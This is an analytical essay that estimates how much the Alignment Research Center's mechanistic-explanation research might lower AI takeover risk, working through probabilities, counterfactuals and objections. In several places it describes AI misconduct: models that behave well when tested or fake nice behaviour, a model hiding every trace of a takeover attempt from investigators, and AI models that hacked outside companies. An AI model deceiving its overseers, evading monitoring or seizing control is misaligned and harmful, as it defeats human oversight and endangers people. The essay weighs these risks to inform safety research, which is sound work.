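# Estimating how much one alignment research organisation reduces the risk of AI takeover

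## What is being estimated

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many people who fund it or work in it hope mainly to reduce takeover risk, the probability that AI systems permanently take control away from humans. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, estimated how much the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might reduce this risk. He founded ARC, a small non-profit, in 2021 and had just returned to lead it. He gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He believed that success would cut takeover risk by a lot, and that ARC's work would also help in some smaller ways. Overall, he expected ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

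### Christiano and ARC

Christiano took his doctorate in statistical learning theory at UC Berkeley and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC. According to METR's profile *Paul Christiano*, he also led the research for a paper on training AI systems from human preferences. Developers later used that approach to turn language models into chatbots. He was then technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, and he explained why in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

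The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and its current work is mostly theoretical. Its researchers reject a method as soon as they can think of a plausible way for it to fail, so they can discard most ideas on paper. They accept that this may make them miss methods that would work on realistic models. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. Its one large offshoot, METR, evaluates advanced AI models and began as an ARC project called ARC Evals.

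ARC studies neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. A network's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings that are adjusted by training, not written by hand. Developers can observe what a network does, but they generally cannot work out from the settings what it would do in circumstances they have not tried. ARC wants mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a network's behaviour derived from its internal computation rather than from samples of its outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how Winer and his colleagues hope to use them. They would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it, use that structure to estimate how often the network would fail catastrophically, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. Unlike ordinary testing, this would not require observing a failure first, which matters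 if a capable system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The plan depends on a bet that such explanations exist and that computers can find them with a feasible amount of computation.

### One figure in several units

Christiano's example shows that by "a couple percent" he means a relative reduction, the share of the original risk that is removed. Takeover risk falls from 20% to 19.6% in his example, an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points, which is 2% of the original 20%. Reading the phrase as two percentage points would imply a fall from 20% to 18%, which is five times as large and a much bolder claim for six people to make.

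Reductions in this kind of risk are often very small, so people compare them in units smaller than a percentage point. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects whether or not it kills everyone. One basis point of existential risk equals 100 microdooms.

| | Christiano's meaning | The misreading |
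|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk | 20% to 19.6% | 20% to 18% |
| Relative reduction | 2% | 10% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| In basis points | 40 | 200 |
| In microdooms | 4,000 | 20,000 |

It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures. Without ARC, 200 of them end in takeover; with ARC, 196 do.

In the last row of the table, every takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. This is a reasonable convention, but a takeover might not kill most people. In 2023 Christiano put the probability of takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%. Somebody who counted only deaths would credit the same research with a smaller reduction in risk.

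The relative figure also doesn't show the initial level of risk. If ARC removes 2% of the risk, someone who thinks takeover is 10% likely should credit it with a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, while someone who thinks takeover is 50% likely should credit it with 1 percentage point. The 20% in Christiano's sentence is only an example, though he has indicated that his overall probability of takeover is around 20–30%.

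Christiano has since published other figures, but they cover fixed periods and the 20% has no end date, so none of them replaces it. In September he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the one-year risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". About a week before that interview came out, he told an audience in Toronto that takeover was a high risk within three years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These statements suggest that he came to see the danger as nearer. A nearer danger leaves ARC less time to finish its work, so it would be wrong to raise the starting risk and assume that the 2% stays the same.

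### Expected value

The 19.6% is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a medical team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a treatment that saves 1,000 lives, and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected effect is 100 lives saved (0.1 × 1,000), although it will save either 1,000 or none.

Estimating the expected reduction in takeover risk means averaging probabilities. For example, a project might have a one-in-four chance of success. Success would lower takeover risk from 40% to 20%, and failure would leave it at 40%. Before anyone knows the outcome, the overall risk is 35%, which is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 40%. The expected reduction is therefore five percentage points, though the project will actually lower the risk by either twenty points or nothing.

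ARC's 0.4 points should be read in the same way. On Christiano's numbers, ARC will probably miss its main goal, and the risk will then fall by whatever the smaller paths contribute. There is a modest chance that the risk falls by a great deal. These numbers also give a second reason to reject the two-point reading, because a 10% chance of success would produce an expected fall of two points by itself only if success removed the entire 20% risk.

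### Compared with what

An organisation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If ARC proves a theorem in 2027 that a university group would otherwise have proved in 2028, ARC's counterfactual impact is one extra year of having the theorem. That year could matter a lot if developers build superhuman AI during it, and very little if they build it in 2035.

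Christiano writes that ARC doing its work now significantly increases the probability of success. This is a counterfactual claim, but he does not say how large the increase is. The 10% is the chance that ARC succeeds. Other people might have achieved some of those successes in time without ARC, and a careful estimate would subtract them. It would also account for what ARC's staff would do if ARC did not exist. Christiano passed up many other options to lead ARC, and some of those would presumably have lowered the risk too.

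A donor or applicant faces a narrower question, because ARC will carry on with or without them. They need to know its marginal impact, which is what the next person or dollar adds. Average impact is the total divided by the resources that produced it, and marginal impact cannot be worked out from it alone. If ARC's work is worth 4,000 microdooms and five researchers do it, the average is 800 microdooms each. (These figures are only illustrative, and 800 is probably too high, since Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly and the 4,000 would then be the work of more people.) A sixth researcher might add 200 microdooms, say, because the first five have already taken the most promising problems and would have to spend time training the newcomer. Or the sixth might add more than 800 by filling a gap that slows everyone else down.

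Counterfactual reasoning also applies to the applicant. If ARC would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, the applicant's contribution is the difference between what the two would achieve at ARC, plus whatever the other candidate achieves elsewhere.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

No experiment could check the 0.4 points directly, because nobody can rerun the 2030s many times with and without ARC. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to judge spending in this area, lists randomised trials as "Impossible" and natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to create comparable groups, as "Unlikely". It lists estimating the reduction in risk directly as feasible "With effort", but gives only a "Maybe" on whether to recommend it. It more readily recommends estimating intermediate outputs and applying sanity checks.

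That preference is understandable, since proofs and working tools are much easier to assess than changes in the probability of takeover. But a foundation choosing between ARC's theorems and another group's monitoring software also needs some view of how much each would lower the risk, as does a researcher choosing between two job offers. They act on such a view even if they never write it down. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people see where they disagree. For example, one person may doubt that ARC will succeed, while another doubts that success would change much.

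These estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is, given what that person knows. Somebody who gives ARC a 10% chance of success thinks this is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. A person's probabilities should still be consistent with each other and change when evidence arrives, and over many forecasts, events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen about one time in ten. There is no such track record for AI takeover, which is a large part of why estimates of its probability vary so much.

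Christiano says his figures are rough. He wrote in a footnote that his September numbers were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". In 2023 he asked readers to treat an earlier set as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% another.

If a person's view of total takeover risk can drift by several points from week to week, they cannot detect a reduction from 20% to 19.6% by estimating the risk with and without ARC and subtracting. The noise in the two estimates would be much larger than the 0.4-point difference. The only workable method is to estimate the difference itself, by asking what ARC might achieve, how likely that is and how much it would help. An error in the 20% then matters much less, because it affects both sides of the comparison.

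Christiano also has obvious reasons to think well of ARC's work, since he runs the organisation and made the estimate while recruiting for it. But he probably knows the work better than any outsider does. An outsider is better off examining the inputs one at a time than deciding whether to trust the total.

### The three inputs

The calculation needs three inputs:

absolute reduction = (chance of success × value of success) + smaller paths

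The chance of success is the probability that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. To meet Christiano's demanding standard for success, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, do so for models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. The value of success is how many percentage points lower takeover risk would be if ARC met that standard than if it had not done the work. The smaller paths are all the other ways the work lowers the risk, whether or not ARC reaches its main goal. Their contribution is also measured in expected percentage points.

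Christiano gives a figure for the first input, about 10%, and an example of the total, 0.4 points. He describes the value of success only as "a lot" and gives no figure for the smaller paths. Many combinations of these two unknowns would produce the same total. ARC might have a very valuable main goal and gain almost nothing from the smaller paths, or have a less valuable main goal and gain much more from them. The difference matters to a funder because the two parts can fail separately. If ARC learned that mechanistic explanations of large networks are too hard to find, the main goal's contribution would drop to roughly zero, but the contribution of the smaller paths might hardly change.

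## The chance that the ambitious goal is reached

The first input is the chance of success, which Christiano puts at about 10%. To judge this estimate, we need to consider what success would require, how far ARC has got, and how much each new result should change it.

### What counts as success

Christiano sets three conditions. First, ARC must be able to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently. The largest models have trillions of parameters (numerical settings), so nobody could explain such a model by hand. A method that needed far more computing power than training would be of little use to a developer. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

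Second, the methods must work on models trained on real-world data. A chess program can learn from the rules alone, so its play follows, in principle, entirely from the rules and the training procedure. A language model also learns facts about the world, and no analysis of its internal workings could show why those facts are true. ARC therefore has to separate the facts from the computation that uses them.

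Third, the explanations must give accurate estimates of how a model behaves, including estimates that nobody could get by running it many times, such as the probability of a catastrophic action that it would take only once in a trillion conversations.

ARC also faces the deadline set by broadly superhuman AI, so it could be right about neural networks and still run out of time. (AI systems might then finish the research themselves, which matters for what ARC's success is worth.)

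### Two bets

Christiano thinks the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Suppose somebody simulates billiard balls, expects them to end up evenly spread over the table, and finds more on the left. Mathematicians and physicists would assume there was a reason and keep looking for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this assumption the "no coincidence principle". Christiano argues that in nearly every such case people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough for their predictions to match the experiment. He believes neural networks are like other computations, only much more complicated, and thinks this bet is very likely to pay off.

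One possible exception is the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, recalls that he and his colleagues looked for a simple reason and could not find one.

The other bet is that people can find these explanations with a feasible amount of work. Training produces complicated behaviour by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that each improve the network's score a little. ARC hopes that a similar search, running alongside training, could find an explanation of that behaviour with a similar amount of computation. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely.

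Cryptography gives one reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network hid its workings this well, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. This is why ARC plans to monitor the whole of training, as Winer explains. Matolcsi has pointed out that this could be difficult in practice, because developers often build on a model they trained earlier and ARC might have to ask them to train a new one from scratch.

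### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned its general hopes into a more specific conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in a billion billion, and estimating it by sampling would take roughly a billion billion runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using only about three million runs.

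According to the principle, for any computation that starts from a random input, there is a mechanistic way to estimate the average output that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimator may need an explanation of the computation, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to use it.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer's working rule is that an estimator should never assume unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. If a network gives good answers to 100 random questions, sampling suggests that nearly all its answers are good. A mechanistic estimator uses those 100 results but doesn't extrapolate to other answers without a structural reason.

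ARC's clearest success so far involves untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is about estimating a particular network's average output over random inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer mixes its inputs according to the weights and then usually replaces negative results with zero.

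A single unit illustrates how to calculate an average output without samples. Suppose the unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

A full network has no such exact formula, so Wu and colleagues approximate, without running the network on any input. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the mean and spread of each unit in the first layer, and how the units vary together. From these they calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output. They can also track finer departures from a bell curve, which takes more computing but usually gives a better answer.

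Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method reduces the computation sampling needs by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the network is wide and the target accuracy is high. In their experiments on networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

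The results for rare events matter more for safety. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. With the same amount of computing, the mechanistic method had a typical error of under 30% on events a hundred times rarer than that. The researchers also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

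These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise the code, which is probably fixable. The random weights are a much bigger limitation, because an untrained network has no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the explanation up to date as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve very important, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track.

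### How far along the work is

Winer lists five ingredients that ARC's plan needs. Their state varies a lot.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Working for wide random networks and some random mathematical problems |
| Ways to detect structure during training and pass it to the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
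| Ways to handle real-world data | Definite technical questions that ARC has barely started on |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | Little recent work; in Winer's view, the most neglected part |
| A way to detect good results achieved for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise mathematical statement of the idea |

Nearly all the progress is in the top row. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended that progress to several other families of problem, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles, but none of these has learned parameters either. ARC has also made partial progress on one narrow kind of trained network, which has a very wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained.

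The second row is probably the best place to look for early signs of success or failure. Winer expects good toy examples there to be a big win and warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has already built a suitable test, *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The gap between 1,500 parameters and trillions may make ARC's position look worse than it is, because a truly automatic method could scale quickly once it worked.

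The last two rows are not among Christiano's conditions for success. ARC could meet all three conditions and still need to work out what to train a model to do, so an estimate of the value of success has to allow for that remaining work.

### A former researcher's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. ARC took his criticisms seriously enough that Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, directed readers to three posts in which Matolcsi set them out.

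Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. A language model will often continue "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history. Nothing inside the model could explain this any further, so an explanation of the model has to accept it as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts brute facts too readily, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", which a deceptive model would make appear true. Matolcsi did not see how anyone could decide which regularities to accept as brute facts.

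He also thought ARC had no way to direct a limited amount of explanatory work to the right questions. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might put enormous effort into rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people. If the model uses a search engine or a Python interpreter, fully explaining its success would seem to require explaining those too.

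Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious agenda would succeed at roughly zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, and said that, given the stakes, he would have been obliged to keep working at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. This makes his number hard to treat as an ordinary forecast. It is better read as evidence that someone who spent over a year on the problem thought success very unlikely.

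In a 2026 reply, Christiano said he thinks ARC now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, and that the answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC no longer accepts any brute facts about a purely computational system. For a chess program, for example, it should be possible to derive how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC allows brute facts only about outside data, and prefers simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". A fact like "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it.

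He also thinks ARC no longer needs to ration explanations. The new plan is to build a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. It leaves unimportant details to the estimator, which can work out more of them with more computing time. Some rationing would still be needed when deciding which facts about the outside world to learn.

This reply makes the later stages of the plan look more feasible, but Christiano accepts that it makes the earlier ones harder. ARC now has to explain everything a network has learned, whereas it previously hoped to explain only the dangerous parts. No one has tested the new treatment of real-world data, which ARC is postponing until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he wasn't following the work closely enough to judge the reply. An outsider should probably raise their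 estimate of success a little, mainly because a plan that can fail in a clear way is easier to improve.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to check the 10% is to divide success into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. Four steps at 56% each give about 10% (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10), so the overall chance can be 10% even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

Splitting the estimate into Christiano's two bets brings it closer to ARC's actual plan. He thinks it very likely that explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is feasible at less than even. If those chances are 90% and 40%, both bets succeed 36% of the time. An overall chance of 10% then requires a 28% chance that everything else succeeds, since 0.36 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10. The 90%, 40% and 28% are illustrative, because Christiano gives no such breakdown.

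"Everything else" includes handling real-world data, making the estimates accurate enough and finishing before the deadline. For such a small group, 28% seems fairly generous, though AI assistance could greatly speed up the work. A reader who agreed with Christiano about the bets but gave the rest only 10% would put the overall chance at 3.6%.

This method can easily produce a number that is too low. Each step's probability should be conditional on the previous steps succeeding, but people often estimate every step using only what they know today. If ARC managed to explain trained networks automatically, that would show that networks can be explained and that the team is very capable, and both would make the remaining steps more likely to succeed. If the first of the four steps has a 56% chance and each later one rises to 80% once the previous step has succeeded, the total is 29%, almost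 three times the original answer. Christiano expects a link of this kind. He thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably already have failed to explain networks in simple computational settings.

The calculation also goes wrong if a forecaster treats a step as essential when there is another route. In 2025, for example, Matolcsi considered rationing explanations crucial and had no idea how to do it. Giving that step a 20% chance would have divided the total by five, but a year later ARC decided that it could mostly do without the step. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, so merely describing a plan in more detail can make it look hopeless. Critics call this pattern of errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

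The opposite mistake, leaving out a necessary step, makes the estimate too high. The safest approach is to use a few broad steps, state what each one assumes, and consider how else ARC could reach the same result.

### Comparing ARC with other projects

A forecaster can also ignore the details of ARC's plan and ask how often similar projects, called a reference class, succeed.

Mathematical conjectures are one possible reference class, since ARC's plan depends on several. Famous ones can take a very long time to settle. The four-colour theorem took from 1852 to 1976, the Poincaré conjecture from 1904 to 2003, and Fermat's Last Theorem from 1637 to 1994. If we assume, for illustration, that conjectures like these have a half-life of 100 years, the chance of settling a particular one in any five-year period is about 3%.

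This comparison is probably too pessimistic. These conjectures are famous partly because they went unproved for so long, while mathematicians answer many other questions quickly and then forget them. ARC also needs only algorithms that work, not a proof of the matching sampling principle, and engineers often have working algorithms long before anyone can prove why they work. AI systems are now settling mathematical questions too, so the pace of earlier centuries is a poor guide to the next five years. But settling a conjecture can mean disproving it, which would usually be bad for ARC.

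Ambitious research programmes resemble ARC more closely, but their success rate is hard to measure. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove that mathematics was free of contradictions, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible in the form Hilbert wanted. Many mathematicians worked for several decades to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and succeeded. Historians remember such programmes because they were important, but nobody keeps a list of the plans that came to nothing. A success rate taken from the famous cases would therefore be much too high.

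Drug development has better records. Regulators eventually approve around one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials, which happens to match Christiano's figure. But a drug enters human trials only after promising results in the laboratory and usually in animals. ARC's method has not yet worked on its smallest trained networks, so ARC looks more like a company whose drug has not reached human trials, when the odds of approval are lower.

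None of these classes fits well enough to replace a judgement about ARC itself. Together they give little reason for an estimate above 10%, and they make a few percent quite reasonable.

### Learning from a refuted conjecture

Any initial estimate should change as results arrive. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger version of the matching sampling principle was very likely false.

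The original principle requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling. ARC's stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better, in the sense that the sum of its squared errors stays finite as the computing budget grows. With sampling, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

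ARC wanted this conjecture to be true because AI systems might then have been able to do much of the search for mechanistic estimators. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, which makes it hard to ask an AI system to search for such estimators directly. "Beats sampling by this measure" is completely formal, and AI systems are much better at working towards formal targets.

ARC had worked on the conjecture for around six months and was about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between the two organisations. ARC checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC found estimators that beat sampling in this way for several particular problems.

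The work took about a person-year from ARC's researchers and visitors. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake because, from what they knew at the time, they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. But the counterexample made its researchers only slightly less confident in the principle and in the feasibility of the whole agenda.

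We can use Bayes' rule to put a number on "small". A 10% chance of success means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the counterexample is if ARC is going to fail than if it is going to succeed. If the ratio is 1.1, the odds become 1 to 9.9 and the chance of success falls to about 9.2%. If it is 2, the odds become 1 to 18 and the chance falls to about 5.3%. Both ratios are illustrative, since ARC has not published one.

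A ratio near 1.1 seems more reasonable than 2. The conjecture was a possible shortcut that ARC's plan never required, and an imperfect one, because some refined sampling methods pass the same formal test without being mechanistic. Still, a ratio somewhat above 1.1 may be justified, because ARC's researchers misjudged a question very close to their own specialism, and an organisation is likely to judge its own setbacks a little leniently. A ratio of 1.3 would give an estimate of about 7.9%.

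### What a year without failure would mean

In August 2026 Christiano wrote that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. If that period passes without bad news, that would be some evidence that ARC will succeed.

If organisations in ARC's position have a 10% chance of success, then about 10 out of 100 would succeed and 90 would fail. If half of the failures became clear within a year, 45 organisations would drop out and 55 would remain. The same 10 would still succeed, so the chance for each remaining organisation would be 10 out of 55, or about 18%. If only a fifth of the failures became clear in that time, the chance would rise to just 12%. The size of the increase depends heavily on this share, for which Christiano gives no figure.

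The estimate should stay at 10% at the start of the year, because it has a 45% chance of falling to roughly zero and a 55% chance of rising to 18%, which averages out to about 10%. The rise is justified only if ARC spends the year on tests that it could visibly fail and reports the results, since an outsider would learn very little from a year in which it attempted nothing difficult.

A quiet year also leaves ARC less time. In Patel's November 2026 interview, Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three within a year, if nothing slows development down. If such a system would end ARC's chance of success, and ARC cannot finish within a year, then ARC has enough time in at most two thirds of futures. It would need at least a 15% chance of success in those futures to keep its overall chance at 10%. Better AI tools might allow ARC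 to finish sooner, so this calculation could be too pessimistic. But anyone who has shortened their timelines since August has reason to reconsider the 10%.

Progress on trained networks would be much stronger evidence than a lack of bad news. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope for realistic cases. If ARC did this on the AlgZoo networks, and the result were five times as likely in futures where ARC eventually succeeds as in those where it fails, a 10% estimate of ARC's chance of success would rise to about 36%.

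## What success would be worth

If ARC reached its main goal, takeover risk would fall but not disappear. How much it fell would depend on whether existing methods were going to fail, whether the result came in time, whether developers used it, and whether somebody else would have found it anyway. Christiano has given a figure only for the chance that existing methods fail.

### When existing methods would fail

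Existing methods are today's ways of training, monitoring and testing AI systems for safety, along with their direct extensions. In *Returning to ARC*, the August 2026 post that also contains the 10% estimate, Christiano guesses that these methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before broadly superhuman AI. He later explained that "break down" means developers could not use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

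Christiano thinks most current research does one of three things. Some researchers adjust training to make a model more likely to behave well in new situations. This would fail if very capable models always ended up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers set it up. Others build monitoring and restrictions to prevent a takeover attempt from succeeding. These stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. The rest try to detect misalignment, but a developer who finds it still needs a way to respond. Slowing down is one option, though Christiano thinks it would be very hard to delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Since he expects many of these methods to succeed or fail together, he wants a backup that works differently, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising candidate.

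Christiano's 20–30% is close to his overall probability of takeover, but he says this is partly a coincidence. Existing methods might be good enough in principle, but developers might still apply them badly and lose control. He considers this fairly likely and calls it one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Existing methods might also break down without causing a takeover, if researchers find another approach or companies and governments agree not to build systems they cannot control.

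The table shows one possible division of a 20% takeover risk. The 25% is the middle of Christiano's range, and the 20% total is his example. The other inputs are illustrative.

| | Existing methods break down | Existing methods hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of takeover in that case | 44% | 12% | |
| Contribution to takeover risk | 11 points | 9 points | 20 points |
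| Share that ARC's success removes | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| Points that ARC's success removes | 8.8 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

On these numbers, success cuts takeover risk from 20% to 9.4%. It removes most of the risk in cases where existing methods fail, since this is the problem ARC is trying to solve. Some risk remains because developers would still have to decide what behaviour to train for, and could make mistakes with a new method. Success helps much less where existing methods work, because any takeover would then happen through developers being careless or in a hurry, and they would probably be careless with ARC's method too.

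The two shares are hard to estimate, and the result depends heavily on them. If success removed only half of the risk in the breakdown cases and a tenth of the rest, the total risk would fall by 6.4 percentage points, or 32%.

### The dispute over "existing methods"

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned this whole category of work in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano had written that today's AI systems are not aligned with what people intend, and Habryka could not see how methods that fail on current systems could "scale" to superhuman ones. He also thought that most alignment work in practice consists of building more training tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour. As evidence that this achieves little, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models hacked outside companies. He said these had happened at roughly similar rates for every developer's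 models, despite large differences in how much each had invested in alignment.

Christiano replied that existing systems are misaligned but will not take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder. The methods he has in mind include adjusting the training tasks, training on documents about the intended behaviour, and using one AI model to monitor another. Habryka thought the case that adjusting training tasks would be enough to align superintelligence was very weak, though he agreed it was not impossible.

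The category therefore seems usable, though very broad, and the disagreement is mostly about how likely the methods are to work. Thinking well of current models doesn't settle this. Evan Hubinger describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, but he remains very worried about future ones.

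Christiano may have become more pessimistic himself. By Patel's summary, Christiano thought in November that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That fits a 20–30% chance of breakdown only if several approaches together do much better than any one alone. Three independent approaches with a 45% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one works. If all three depended on the same assumption, the chance would stay at 45%. Christiano thinks existing methods are highly correlated, so the November view seems to imply a higher chance of breakdown. However, controlling superintelligence may be a harder test than the one he had in mind in August.

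The next table changes the chance of breakdown and keeps the other illustrative inputs the same.

| Chance of breakdown | Takeover risk | Points that success removes | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 5.7 | 37% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 10.6 | 53% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 18.8 | 67% |
| 90% | 40.8% | 31.9 | 78% |

Someone as pessimistic as Habryka should therefore value ARC's success much more than Christiano does, if they believe ARC's method would work where other methods fail.

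### Can an explanation capture what people want?

Another commenter doubted that it would, arguing that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their situation, rather than a property of the model. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one case and negligent in another, and the difference may depend on facts that appear nowhere in the model. If so, even a complete explanation of the model's computation would not show which of its features matter.

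Christiano has partly answered this in replies to similar questions. ARC is starting with purely computational questions, which have an exact meaning, and he thinks things people can observe are still straightforward to define. He has some ideas for handling facts that nobody can observe directly, but says they are far from complete.

Christiano also doesn't expect an explanation to state that a model is trying to take over. An operator would instead ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimated probability should jump when the model begins a takeover attempt. This test would miss a model that could hide every trace from investigators. To catch such a model, the operator could ask what investigators would find if they first shut down all the AI systems. Christiano thinks reliable answers to questions like this would provide most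 of what people want from alignment, though he does not consider the approach foolproof.

The commenter's objection is more serious for alignment in general than for takeover, because developers can prevent a takeover by ruling out a fairly narrow set of actions. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about specific properties, such as whether a system concealed information or did something irreversible without confirmation. The objection is therefore a good reason to lower the 80% in the first table somewhat, but not to near zero.

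### Arriving in time

The 10.6 points also depend on ARC finishing before the danger arrives. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) illustrates how much informed people disagree about timing. Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

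Suppose, for illustration, that ARC has a 2% chance of success if such AI arrives before 2029 and a 12% chance if it arrives later. With Erdil's 20% chance of early arrival, the overall chance of success is 10% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12%). With a 50% chance of early arrival, it is 7%, and Kokotajlo's view would make it lower still.

People who expect powerful AI sooner often also think it is more dangerous, which makes success more valuable. If success always removes 53% of the risk, a 7% chance of success with a starting risk of 29% is worth about as much as a 10% chance with a starting risk of 20%.

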